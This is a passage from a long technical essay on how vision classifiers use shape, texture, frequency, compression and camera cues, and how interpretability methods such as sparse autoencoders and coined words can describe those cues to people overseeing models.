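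*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion using pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. One arrangement might show a wolf and the other an elephant, and a network gets credit only if it recognises both. Training on stylised pictures or adversarial examples greatly increased shape bias but had little or no effect on this score. A network's shape bias can therefore rise because it has become worse at using texture, even if it is no better at using the arrangement of parts.

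Finally, researchers define "texture" differently. Geirhos and colleagues call a region a texture if its statistics are the same throughout, and they say it can contain small shapes. Burgert and colleagues use the word for repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and treat the contours of an object's parts as "local shape". A network that responded to repeated bottle outlines could therefore be using texture by the first definition and shape by the second.

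### Suppressing shape, texture and colour separately

Burgert and colleagues tested which kinds of information networks need, rather than which they use when cues conflict. They weakened one kind of information at a time in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained.

To suppress shape, they cut each picture into a grid of squares and shuffled the squares. They treated a 3×3 grid as removing global shape and a 6×6 grid as removing local shape. To suppress texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly keeps strong edges, and to suppress colour, they converted the picture to greyscale. They repeated some tests with a second set of operations, rotating each square in place for shape, applying Gaussian blur for texture, and shuffling the colour channels for colour.

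They checked the shape and texture operations on 800 photographs, using two measures of fine detail and two of edge structure. The table shows the average for each pair, with the original photograph's value set to 1.

| Operation | Intended to suppress | Fine detail left | Edge structure left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling, 6×6 | Shape | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Rotating squares, 6×6 | Shape | 1.00 | 0.29 |
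| Bilateral filter | Texture | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian blur | Texture | 0.35 | 0.66 |

Twenty people and 12 networks then classified 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories. Each person saw only one version of each photograph and chose from written names instead of icons. They could press a "not clear" button if they couldn't recognise a picture. The table shows accuracy on altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals, for people and seven of the networks.

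| Observer | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Bilateral filter | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| ViT (transformer) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
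| CLIP (transformer) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy after texture suppression but only 28% after the 6×6 shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that newer training methods and architectures can reduce this reliance. The two versions of ResNet-50 share an architecture, so comparing them supports the claim about training. But EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 also had fairly modern training and did as badly on shuffled pictures as the standard ResNet-50. CLIP came closest to the human results.

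A ResNet-50 had classified most of the 800 photographs with high confidence, so they may have been unusually easy. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average share of accuracy retained was 62% after filtering and 24% after the 6×6 shuffle. Shuffling reduced accuracy more than filtering did in 88% of classes. Classification depended unusually little on local shape for classes such as corn, guacamole, zebras and stone walls, which all have a distinctive surface.

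### Differences between fields

Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s on five datasets from each of three fields. For everyday photographs, shuffling reduced performance the most. For medical images, the networks depended more on colour. For aerial and satellite images, they depended more on texture, though removing colour also noticeably reduced performance. The dependence on texture makes sense because classes such as farmland often consist of a repeated pattern without a clear outline.

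However, "colour in medical imaging" is too broad a description. The medical datasets included blood cells, tissue slides, skin lesions and retinas, where colour can be diagnostic, but also chest X-rays, which are already grey. Converting the X-rays to greyscale changes nothing, so the result provides little evidence about what an X-ray classifier uses.

Part of the contrast may also come from pretraining. The main results for everyday photographs came from networks pretrained on ImageNet, while the medical and remote sensing networks were trained from scratch. When Burgert and colleagues pretrained the remote sensing networks too, the losses from removing texture or colour shrank by up to 20%, and those from removing shape grew by up to 7%. The overall pattern remained similar, so pretraining probably doesn't explain the whole contrast.

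### Whether shuffling removes only shape

"Local shape" is also a name, and the evidence for it depends on what shuffling does to a picture. Shuffling creates sharp lines where unrelated squares meet. The measures of fine detail can't reveal this addition, because Burgert and colleagues capped them at 1. In a separate control, the researchers copied the lines from a shuffled picture onto the original, leaving the squares in place. These are the percentages of accuracy retained with an 8×8 grid:

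| Network | Lines only | Shuffled squares |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 54.0 | 6.9 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 55.4 | 34.4 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 91.1 | 34.7 |

Burgert and colleagues are right that the lines can't account for the whole effect. But for the standard ResNet-50, the lines alone caused a loss of 46 percentage points, about half the loss from shuffling. The lines also interrupt some contours, so this control doesn't fully separate the two explanations. Burgert and colleagues ran the control with 2×2, 4×4 and 8×8 grids, but not with the 6×6 grid used for their main result.

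Shuffling can also disturb texture. The pictures are 224 pixels wide, so each square in a 6×6 grid is about 37 pixels wide. BagNets are networks whose detectors each cover only a small window of a picture. Geirhos and colleagues report that a BagNet with 33×33-pixel windows put the right ImageNet class among its top five guesses 86.4% of the time, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50. A window of that size fits inside a single square at only about 2% of positions, so nearly all the windows on a shuffled picture would contain a seam, even if the network relied only on fur. A large drop in accuracy after shuffling therefore doesn't prove that a network was using contours.

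The improvement from modern training may have another explanation. Modern recipes often paste a rectangle from one training picture into another or blank out part of the picture. This exposes the network to artificial edges and missing context during training, so it may cope better with shuffled squares without relying less on local shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such similarities between training and test images may affect their results.

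### A reply that reverses the ranking

The two main suppressions also differ in strength. The bilateral filter left about half of the fine detail, while the 6×6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the edge structure, but these measures have no common scale. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* that shifting a picture sideways by five pixels sharply lowers the edge scores without making the object harder to recognise.

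They propose comparing operations that do equal damage to the differences between categories. Their program describes each picture by a fixed set of measurements of its patterns at several scales. It then calculates J, the spread between the categories' averages divided by the spread within categories. The damage is

SDI = 1 − J(altered pictures) / J(original pictures)

If an operation lowers J from 4 to 3, for instance, its SDI (Semantic Degradation Index) is 0.25.

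Jiang and colleagues used Gaussian blur to suppress texture and smooth warping to suppress shape. At similar SDI values, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy after blurring than after warping. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

This casts doubt on the earlier ranking but doesn't restore the original claim. Jiang and colleagues changed the operations as well as matching their strength, so the ranking may have reversed partly because warping is gentler than shuffling. Blur also weakens contours, leaving only 0.66 of the edge structure in the measurements by Burgert and colleagues. SDI measures damage to one set of handcrafted features, which may differ from damage to the information a network could use. Comparing shuffling and bilateral filtering at equal SDI would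 help show how much the matching itself changes the result.

### Naming the operation along with the cue

The tests also disagree about how networks compare with each other. Kim and colleagues applied several tests to the same collection of ResNet-50s, including three trained with altered pictures to make them use shape more. Compared with the standard network, these three showed no significant change in the cue-conflict test, a shift towards texture in the test by Burgert and colleagues, and a shift towards shape in the test by Kim and colleagues. Kim and colleagues treat the last result as evidence for their test, but this assumes that the training did make the networks use shape more, which is part of what such a test is meant to check.

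Style transfer and blur are both supposed to remove an object's texture, but they give conflicting results for the ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on stylised pictures to make it ignore texture. In the cue-conflict test, which uses style transfer, this network had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the standard one, so it appears to rely much less on texture. However, blur was the only one of several types of distortion that harmed it more than the standard network, so by that measure it seems to rely on texture more.

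Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the paintings had too much fine detail and that the network learned from them to depend on sharp edges. If so, blur harmed the network by weakening edges, which most people would call part of an object's shape. Both measurements can be correct, since each describes the effect of a particular operation. Saying that a network "relies on texture" adds a claim about what that operation removed.

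An investigator should therefore report the operation and its strength along with the feature's name, for example "keeps 80% of its accuracy after bilateral filtering". To justify the broader word "texture", she would need to show that the networks rank in the same order under several operations that remove surface patterns in different ways, with controls for the operations' effects on edges and colour.

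## Cues that people cannot see or name

People can see texture, but a classifier can also depend on patterns too faint or scattered for them to notice, or on traces that a camera or program leaves in the image. These cues rarely have names to test, so an investigator has to start with a change she can make to the image.

### Waves in a picture

Any greyscale picture is a sum of waves, which are patterns of alternating light and dark stripes. A wave's spatial frequency is the number of times it repeats across the picture. In a photograph of a brick wall with a shadow at one end, the gradual change from light to dark comes mainly from low frequencies, the pattern of the bricks from middle frequencies, and the grain of their surface from high frequencies.

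Suppose the brightness along one row of a picture 224 pixels wide is

120 + 40 cos(2π · 2x/224) + 5 cos(2π · 56x/224)

Here x is the position of the pixel. The first wave repeats twice, which makes broad stripes, and the second repeats 56 times, once every four pixels, which makes fine ones. Deleting the last term removes the fine stripes and keeps the broad ones, much as blurring would. The Fourier transform finds the waves in a real picture, which run in all directions. A program can then delete some of them and add up the rest. Gichoya and colleagues filtered X-rays this way when they searched for the cue to race.

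### A few frequencies can be enough

Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, looked for frequency shortcuts, small sets of frequencies that are enough for a network to recognise a class. They trained a ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes and then took three steps for each class:

1. They deleted one frequency at a time from images of the class and recorded how much the network's loss, the error that training minimises, went up.
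2. They selected the 5% of frequencies whose deletion raised the loss most.
3. They deleted all the other frequencies from the test images of all ten classes and ran the network again.

The true positive rate is the share of the class's images that get the right label, and the false positive rate is the share of other images that get that same label. If both are high after filtering, the selected frequencies make the network more likely to predict the class regardless of what the image shows. The table includes a second network, trained with the repainted images that Geirhos and colleagues designed to discourage the use of texture.

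| Training | Class | True positives, original images | True positives, filtered | False positives, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Zebra | 96% | 80% | 12% |
| Standard | Container ship | 94% | 54% | 19% |
| Standard | Ox | 92% | 2% | 3% |
| Repainted pictures | Zebra | 96% | 6% | 0.2% |
| Repainted pictures | Siamese cat | 96% | 98% | 55% |

The standard network could recognise most zebras from 5% of the frequencies in a picture, but almost no oxen. Training with repainted pictures removed the zebra shortcut but apparently created one for Siamese cats. Similarly, suppressing the background in UrbanCars increased reliance on the second object. However, neither network was trained on such heavily filtered pictures, and a network may predict the same class for any picture that is unlike its training pictures. Testing the networks on a random 5% of frequencies would show how often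 that happens.

Deleting frequencies one at a time also misses those that matter only in combination. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, therefore tested random groups of frequencies. They kept the groups that gave the lowest loss, then searched within them for smaller groups, until about 5% of the frequencies remained. On the same ten classes, they found groups with a true positive rate of at least 60% for six classes, compared with two for the 2023 method. For "airliner", the rate was 88% with the new group and 8% with the old one. Failing to find a frequency shortcut is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

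The new method was also fast enough to run on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The table shows how many classes each of four networks could still recognise at a given rate. The last two are transformers.

| Network | Rate above 10% | Above 50% | Above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 343 | 22 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 421 | 33 | 1 |
| ViT-B | 520 | 54 | 1 |
| CCT | 781 | 142 | 3 |

Random guessing would give 0.1%, so the selected frequencies carry some information about many classes, but they are rarely enough for reliable recognition. The only class above 90% for ResNet-18 was "window screen", where the network recognised 94% of the filtered pictures and 66% of the originals. The 2025 study defines shortcuts by true positives alone, but a picture reduced to a few frequencies may resemble a mesh whatever it originally showed. The false positive rate is therefore needed to tell whether this is the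 very strong shortcut it appears to be.

The networks did better on classes with frequency shortcuts than on other classes when the test pictures were blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted, but worse when the pictures were cartoons, paintings or other renditions. A test on new data can therefore miss a frequency shortcut if the new pictures preserve it.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

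In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) studied predictive patterns that people can't see at all. They define a feature f as a function that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] > 0

which means that f tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is non-robust if an adversary can reverse this relation with tiny changes δ to the images:

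E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] < 0

To find out whether such features exist in ordinary photographs, the researchers built a training set in which only those features could help a network learn to classify normal images. They took an image, say of a dog, chose another class, say "cat", and altered the pixels very slightly until an ordinary classifier classified the image as "cat". They stored the altered image with that label, though a person would still see a dog. They did this for the whole training set, trained a new network on the result, and tested it on normal images with correct labels.

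| Training set | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class fixed for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes of small pictures, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. The last row is the most convincing. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that learns from visible features will call real dogs cats and do worse than chance, so the correct answers must come from the invisible changes. With random labels, a little of the accuracy can come from visible features, because the alterations may strengthen them slightly.

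The experiment's alterations change the original classifier's prediction, so it responds to them. A second network trained on the altered images learns to recognise normal ones, so similar patterns must occur in normal images too. If an edit guided by a classifier's gradient changes the prediction and nobody can see why, the edit can't test a visible name, but it may still have changed a cue that the classifier uses on ordinary photographs.

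Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher, Nakkiran, constructed invisible alterations from which a network can't learn to recognise normal images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions more broadly whether non-robust features are useful enough to count as real features. One test it proposes is whether a network can learn good general representations from them alone.

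Whether non-robust features are shortcuts is also debatable. Unlike the copyright tag on the horse photographs, they keep working on new photographs from the same source, and they fail mainly when someone deliberately alters the image.

### File format and image size

Detectors of AI-generated images are supposed to pick up traces of the generator. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fake or JPEG?* that many training collections store the real photographs as JPEG files and the generated pictures as PNG files. JPEG compression discards some detail, whereas PNG compression does not. A detector can therefore do well by recognising JPEG compression.

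The researchers trained ResNet-50 detectors on one such collection, GenImage. When they compressed the generated test pictures, the detectors labelled many more of them as real. This result is ambiguous because compression may also destroy the generator's traces. They therefore took real photographs of faces, which contain no generator traces, and compressed them from uncompressed files. The table shows how many of these photographs one detector trained on Midjourney pictures labelled as real.

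| Version of the real photographs | Labelled as real |
|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 80.5% |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 94.8% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 98.9% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 100.0% |

At quality 95, most people would see no difference. The same photographs appear in every row, so their content can't explain the rise.

Size was a second cue. Each generator in GenImage produces square pictures of one fixed size, while the real photographs vary. The detectors resize every picture to 224 pixels, which leaves traces that depend on how much the picture was resized. For example, a detector trained on 128-pixel pictures from BigGAN classified most real photographs correctly, except those with a side of 100 to 150 pixels.

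Grommelt and colleagues then trained detectors on real and generated pictures with the same JPEG quality and similar sizes. Average accuracy across generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7%, even though the training set shrank from about 320,000 pictures to 75,000. But accuracy fell by about 7 points when detectors trained on Stable Diffusion were tested on Wukong, whose pictures are the same size as Stable Diffusion's. This suggests the shared size had inflated the earlier score. The matched training set also had equal numbers of real and generated pictures for each kind of object, so the 11-point gain doesn't measure the effect of format and size alone.

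### Traces of cameras and software

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) asked whether general-purpose vision networks also retain such traces. They processed ImageNet pictures with different settings and trained a linear classifier to identify the setting from an encoder's output vector. They tested 47 image encoders, including several CLIP encoders. With vision-language encoders, the classifier's accuracy could exceed 80% for six JPEG compression settings (chance is 17%), three sharpening settings (33%) and three resizing settings (33%).

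Identifying the camera is a harder test, because people photograph different things with different cameras. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 photographs with camera records from Flickr, put different photographers in the training and test sets, and covered the central 95% of each picture. The encoders could then no longer recognise ImageNet objects. Yet with every vision-language encoder, the linear classifier picked the right manufacturer out of nine more than 20% of the time, and with some more than 30%, compared with 11% by guessing. Scores were higher when less of the picture was covered, so without the mask some of the accuracy would have come from the subject matter.

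The researchers tested whether the traces affect other tasks by photographing 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with a different, usually older, digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find its partner among other pictures. Some encoders were almost perfect when the other pictures came from the partner's type of camera. Accuracy could fall below 85% when the other pictures came from the same type of camera as the given photograph, because an encoder's output could be more similar for different scenes from similar cameras than for the same scene from different cameras.

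This is direct evidence that the camera affects CLIP-like similarity scores, but "smartphone" is a loose name for the cause because the two groups of cameras also differ in age, lens and software. Classification accuracy fell only slightly when the researchers assigned processing settings at random. It changed substantially for some encoders when the settings matched either the right class or the wrong ones. Training with random blurring and colour changes reduced the traces.

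### Why a written name is a poor starting point

The usual editing test begins with an instruction such as "remove the bird feeder". A text-guided editor is unlikely to follow any such instruction for a faint compression pattern or a scattered set of frequencies. People can't check the result either, because a failed edit and a successful one look the same when the cue is invisible.

A describing model may not help with a cue like compression. CLIP's vectors contain traces of it, but captions seldom mention it, so CLIP may not connect those traces with any phrase. If the cue is spread over the whole frame, a heat map has no single region to highlight. In tests by Adebayo and colleagues, heat maps failed to reveal blurred backgrounds to users who weren't looking for them.

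The editor can also leave its own traces. Many diffusion editors compress the whole image into a shorter code and then rebuild it, so even the parts outside the edited region change. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) attributes 97% of the shift in the background's frequencies to this compression and rebuilding. One detector labelled 91% of real photographs as fake after they had been compressed and rebuilt without any edit. People could partly notice the shift, but hardly well enough to check an edit by eye. An investigator who uses such an editor should therefore compare the edited image with an unedited copy that the same editor has compressed and rebuilt.

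### Defining the cue by an operation

An investigator can avoid most of these problems by specifying what she does to the pixels or the file instead of what a viewer would see:

1. **Write down the operation and all its settings.** "Re-encode as JPEG at quality 95" is specific enough for someone else to repeat, provided the software and colour settings are also given.
2. **Apply it to every class alike.** If only the generated pictures go through the program, the operation itself becomes a new cue. The starting files matter too, because compressing a JPEG again is different from compressing an uncompressed picture once.
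3. **Measure the change in the classifier's output for each class separately.** A cue for "real" should raise that score for real and generated pictures. A general loss of quality is more likely to lower accuracy without favouring one answer. A control operation of similar strength helps to tell them apart.
4. **Try to predict the label from the isolated signal.** This means training a new classifier on the cue and as little else as possible, then testing it on new images.

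There are several ways to do the second step. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) tests detectors on one collection of uncompressed pictures and another in which the generated pictures have a JPEG quality close to that of the real ones. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) reports results separately for compressed and uncompressed real photographs, so a detector that depends on compression should show a gap between the two.

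The operation, the control and the isolated signal depend on the suspected cue:

| Suspected cue | Operation | Control | Isolated signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band of frequencies | Delete the band | Delete another band of equal total strength | Pictures containing only that band |
| JPEG compression | Re-encode uncompressed pictures | Blur them to lose as much fine detail | Compression settings read from the file |
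| Picture size | Crop all pictures to one size before resizing | Crop the same share without equalising sizes | Width and height as two numbers |
| Camera | Photograph each scene with two cameras | Photograph it twice with one camera | Edges of pictures with the centre covered |

As in the medical cases, the fourth step shows only that a shortcut is available. Even if width and height alone predict "generated" with 95% accuracy, the detector may ignore size. If equalising the sizes changes the detector's answers much more than the control does, the detector probably uses size. If the new classifier can't predict the label, the investigator should repeat the planted-cue check used for the hospital X-rays.

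This procedure suits non-robust features less well, because changing them depends on a trained classifier. To address this, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks with other architectures on the altered images. These networks also learned to recognise unaltered images, so the patterns weren't specific to one architecture.

### When an operation serves as a name

"JPEG artifacts" is a useful name because it refers to an operation that anyone can perform, but it is still ambiguous. Ramos and colleagues studied six kinds of JPEG compression, combining three quality levels with two ways of storing colour, and some encoders could tell them apart. A detector could thus respond to one quality level and not to another. Grommelt and colleagues suggest that a detector may be separating real artifacts from imitations, rather than compressed files from uncompressed ones, because diffusion models trained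 on JPEG files imitate compression artifacts. The blur control in the table tests the broader possibility that the detector responds to any loss of fine detail.

Many invisible cues merely lack a common word. No everyday term means "enlarged from half its size", but the phrase describes the cue completely, and a team could coin a word for it. Some non-robust features may be like this too. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of them respond to small parts of visible features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. "Whiskers" would then be a partial name, because it identifies where to look but not which tiny change in the whiskers alters the model's answer.

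Other cues may have no short description. Five per cent of the frequencies in a 224-pixel picture is about 2,500 entries, and a reader would learn almost nothing from a list of them. The list also isn't unique. When Wang and colleagues repeated their 2025 search on CIFAR-10, they got different frequencies that produced similar patterns of stripes. For non-robust features, the shortest accurate description may be the procedure for producing them, which doesn't describe the pattern itself. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that while a model relies on such features, explanations of it can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. That seems right for a complete explanation, but an accurate name for one visible cue can still be a faithful partial explanation.

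An investigator can test whether a long list of frequencies amounts to a simple cue by replacing the list with a short rule. In the 2023 study, the network labelled a person in zebra-patterned clothes "zebra" with high confidence, so "black and white stripes" is a plausible summary of the zebra frequencies. The investigator could keep only the frequencies that match stripes of a certain width and direction, then compare the true and false positive rates with those for the full list. If the rates are about the same, the rule can replace the list as a description of the cue. If they fall sharply, "stripes" leaves out something the network uses.

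## What verbal descriptions can tell someone overseeing a model

People who approve or monitor a classifier often learn which cues it uses from a sentence such as "this classifier relies on watermarks". They may treat the sentence as a warning, as instructions for removing the cue, or as evidence that nothing else is wrong. A description can be good enough to serve as a warning without showing that the classifier has no other problems.

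An imprecise description of a spurious feature can still be a useful warning. "Watermark" is too broad a name for ResNet-50's carton shortcut, but an overseer who responded by testing the network on cartons without watermarks would still discover how poorly it recognises them. An imprecise description does more harm if it leads people to stop looking for other shortcuts. Hospital staff who are told that a network uses the metal token in an X-ray may cover the token and look no further, although other parts of the image probably also reveal which hospital it came from.

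An instruction for removing the cue needs to define the cue's scope correctly. A filter that blanks out only Chinese writing would miss Korean writing, which triggers the carton shortcut nearly as strongly. If the developer retrains the network instead, it may start relying on another cue, as in the Whac-A-Mole experiments, so the retrained network needs its own tests.

Even if the filter works and the classifier no longer responds to any writing, it might still recognise cartons by warehouse shelves. To conclude that nothing else is wrong, the overseer needs to measure coverage, the share of the classifier's behaviour or internal activity that the named features account for.

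### How much of the activity the features reproduce

Sparse autoencoders provide a convenient measure because they rebuild a layer's activations from a list of features. If x is the original vector, x̂ the rebuilt one and x̄ the average over all inputs, the variance explained is

1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

The fraction of variance explained is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that its autoencoder explained 99.78% of the variance on test images, and interprets this as a sign that the autoencoder's features preserve most of the information.

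*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that an autoencoder trained on a language model can explain nearly all the variance in its activations and still miss much of their structure. In many of these models, a few huge activations put most of the variance along a single direction. If that direction holds 99% of the variance, an autoencoder that reproduces it perfectly but misses 30% of the rest misses only 0.3% of the total. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction. Vision transformers also produce some patches with unusually large activations, so a figure like 99.78% needs to be checked against the variance explained outside any dominant direction.

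Delisle and Tan also ranked the features by how much the model's error grew when they removed each one. In the most affected models, about 47 of the top 50 features had no match when they retrained the autoencoder from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. An overseer who reads a list of the "most important features" may therefore be reading about features that another training run would not produce. When the researchers removed the main direction before training, between 73% and 99.5% of the top features recurred.

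A coverage figure also needs a baseline. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the method to vectors that describe single pixels of Earth-observation data. With 16 features active per pixel, learned features left 2.7% of the variance unexplained, while features with fixed directions left 22%, so an autoencoder can explain 78% of the variance without learning its directions.

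Even a decent score doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used artificial activations built from features the researchers had chosen. Three kinds of autoencoder explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of those features.

### How much the words reproduce

These figures describe the features before anyone has labelled them, and a label may lose most of the information in a feature. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, measured this loss in one layer of a language model. They generated a written explanation of each feature, had another language model predict the feature's activation from the explanation and the surrounding text, and inserted these predictions into the original model. The original model's error rose about as much as when they replaced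 the features' whole output with zeros.

The explanations could still be useful to a person, since small errors in thousands of predictions may add up. But the coverage of the features isn't a measure of the coverage of their labels.

An investigator could run a similar test on an image classifier by asking a vision-language model how strongly each label applies to a picture. She would compare the classifier's answers with its original ones, including its mistakes, because a shortcut often shows up in the mistakes. These invented results show how the figure might shrink:

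| What the later layers receive | Answers that match the original |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction from all features | 96% |
| Labelled features only | 81% |
| Activations predicted from the labels | 52% |
| The layer's average activations | 10% |

Ten per cent of the answers match even without any information about the picture. The labels therefore account for (52 − 10)/(100 − 10), or 47%, of the behaviour that depends on this layer. The intervention may cause some of the remaining 53%, because wrongly predicted activations can form combinations that no photograph produces.

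High coverage, meaning that the labels reproduce most of the model's answers, wouldn't rule out a rare shortcut. If one picture in a thousand has a watermark, labels that miss the watermark could still reproduce 99.9% of the answers. An overseer worried about a particular group, such as emergency patients, should ask for the coverage on that group alone.

### The case for new words

Hewitt and colleagues would probably expect labels to lose much of a concept's meaning, because they argue that machine concepts differ from human ones even where the two seem to match. People who see a familiar word may then wrongly assume it has its usual meaning. For example, researchers at OpenAI found a unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a new label would remind everyone that what the unit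 tracks probably differs from what people mean by sentiment. A short word is also easy to reuse and combine with others, as "house" is in "houseboat".

Their method teaches a language model a new word:

1. The researchers add the word to the model's vocabulary and write it into otherwise ordinary prompts.
2. For each prompt, they supply a preferred response and a rejected one.
3. A program adjusts only the numbers that represent the new word, until the model favours the preferred responses.

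The rest of the model stays fixed, so prompts without the word produce the same outputs as before.

In tests on Gemma, a language model from Google, one new word replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of several hundred words. Gemma never met the length requirement with the ordinary wording, but often did with the new word. A second new word, which stood for variety, made Gemma's guesses much more varied when it had to guess a number from 1 to 9. Without it, Gemma favoured 5 and 7 and had only about a 20% chance of finding the right number within 100 guesses, while random guessing has a 69% chance within ten.

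The third word meant a response that Gemma would score highly. The researchers trained it on the answers that Gemma had scored highest and lowest. Requests for "extremely good" responses, with the new word in place of "good", then produced answers that Gemma scored 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good". In the paper's example, a request for a tiramisu recipe with the second wording produced a refusal, although the training had never combined the word with "not".

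Length and variety are human concepts that already have names, so the first two experiments don't show that machine concepts lack words. The third is closer to what an overseer needs, but the gap is small and the scores came from Gemma. The researchers still had to explain the word to readers by describing the responses in ordinary language, such as "effusive".

An image classifier doesn't take prompts, so a team would have to define a new word for the classifier's cue in another way. The carton shortcut is a good candidate for a new word because neither "watermark" nor "Chinese characters" fits it, and a coined word would stop people from assuming it is either.

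### Teaching a concept without a word

People can also learn a concept from examples. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, did this with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and plays better than any person. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction v in the network's activations, and looked for the v that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to the concept's constraints

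Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, so minimizing it favors directions with few nonzero entries. The constraints require v to fit the positions or sequences of moves in which AlphaZero uses the concept. The researchers then kept only the concepts that they could teach to another program and that contained something absent from human games.

Four grandmasters, all former or current world title holders, studied positions that illustrated these concepts, along with AlphaZero's moves. In one position, most players would capture on the side of the board where the fight is, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves after studying than before.

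Practice may explain part of the improvement, and four of the best players in the world are not typical learners. Schut and colleagues chose them partly because they could generalise from a few positions without an explanation. Still, the result suggests people can grasp some machine concepts that nobody has named.

An overseer of a vision model could study pairs of pictures before and after an edit, along with the classifier's scores, and then predict the scores for new pairs. The new pairs should separate features that usually occur together. In the experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, people who had seen examples of what activates a channel were still poor at telling which part of a picture mattered. People also can't learn a cue from examples if they can't see it.

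### The case for ordinary words

The opposing view is that a longer description can replace a new word, provided it predicts the model's behaviour. "Dense, square characters across the middle of the picture" is clumsy, but a newcomer can understand it at once and test it the same day. A coined word means nothing to an overseer until somebody explains it, usually in ordinary words. Hewitt and colleagues concede that any concept may have some description, but object mainly that it could be too long to use.

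Verbal descriptions need a strict test because fluent phrases are easy to produce, even when they are wrong. SAIA, for example, produced one about park benches after missing both planted cues. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* proposes that explanations of vision models should be understandable, testable in controlled experiments and precise enough to guide an intervention. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) applies a similar standard to language models by comparing their explanations with the results of activation patching. After training, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B each explained their own results better than the other model did.

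Much of the disagreement over whether to coin a new word for a cue or describe it with a long phrase is about convenience. A new word saves time for a team that meets the same cue every week, while a long phrase is better for an overseer who reads one report. Either way, the words need a test that could prove them wrong. The disagreement matters more if no phrase of reasonable length predicts the classifier's output, as may be true of some sets of frequencies. People could then use a new word to refer to the cue, but they still wouldn't know what it is.

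### Two findings about language models

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues studied which of a language model's internal representations the model can report. They calculated a direction in the model's activations for each word in its vocabulary. On average over a thousand prompts, activity along this direction makes the model more likely to say the word, now or later. Combinations of about 25 of these directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations.

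The part of a concept's representation made of word directions accounts for a median of only 6% to 7% of the concept's variance, but it controls much of what the model reports. The researchers asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and then swapped its representation of that item for a different item's. Swapping only the word-direction part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the rest.

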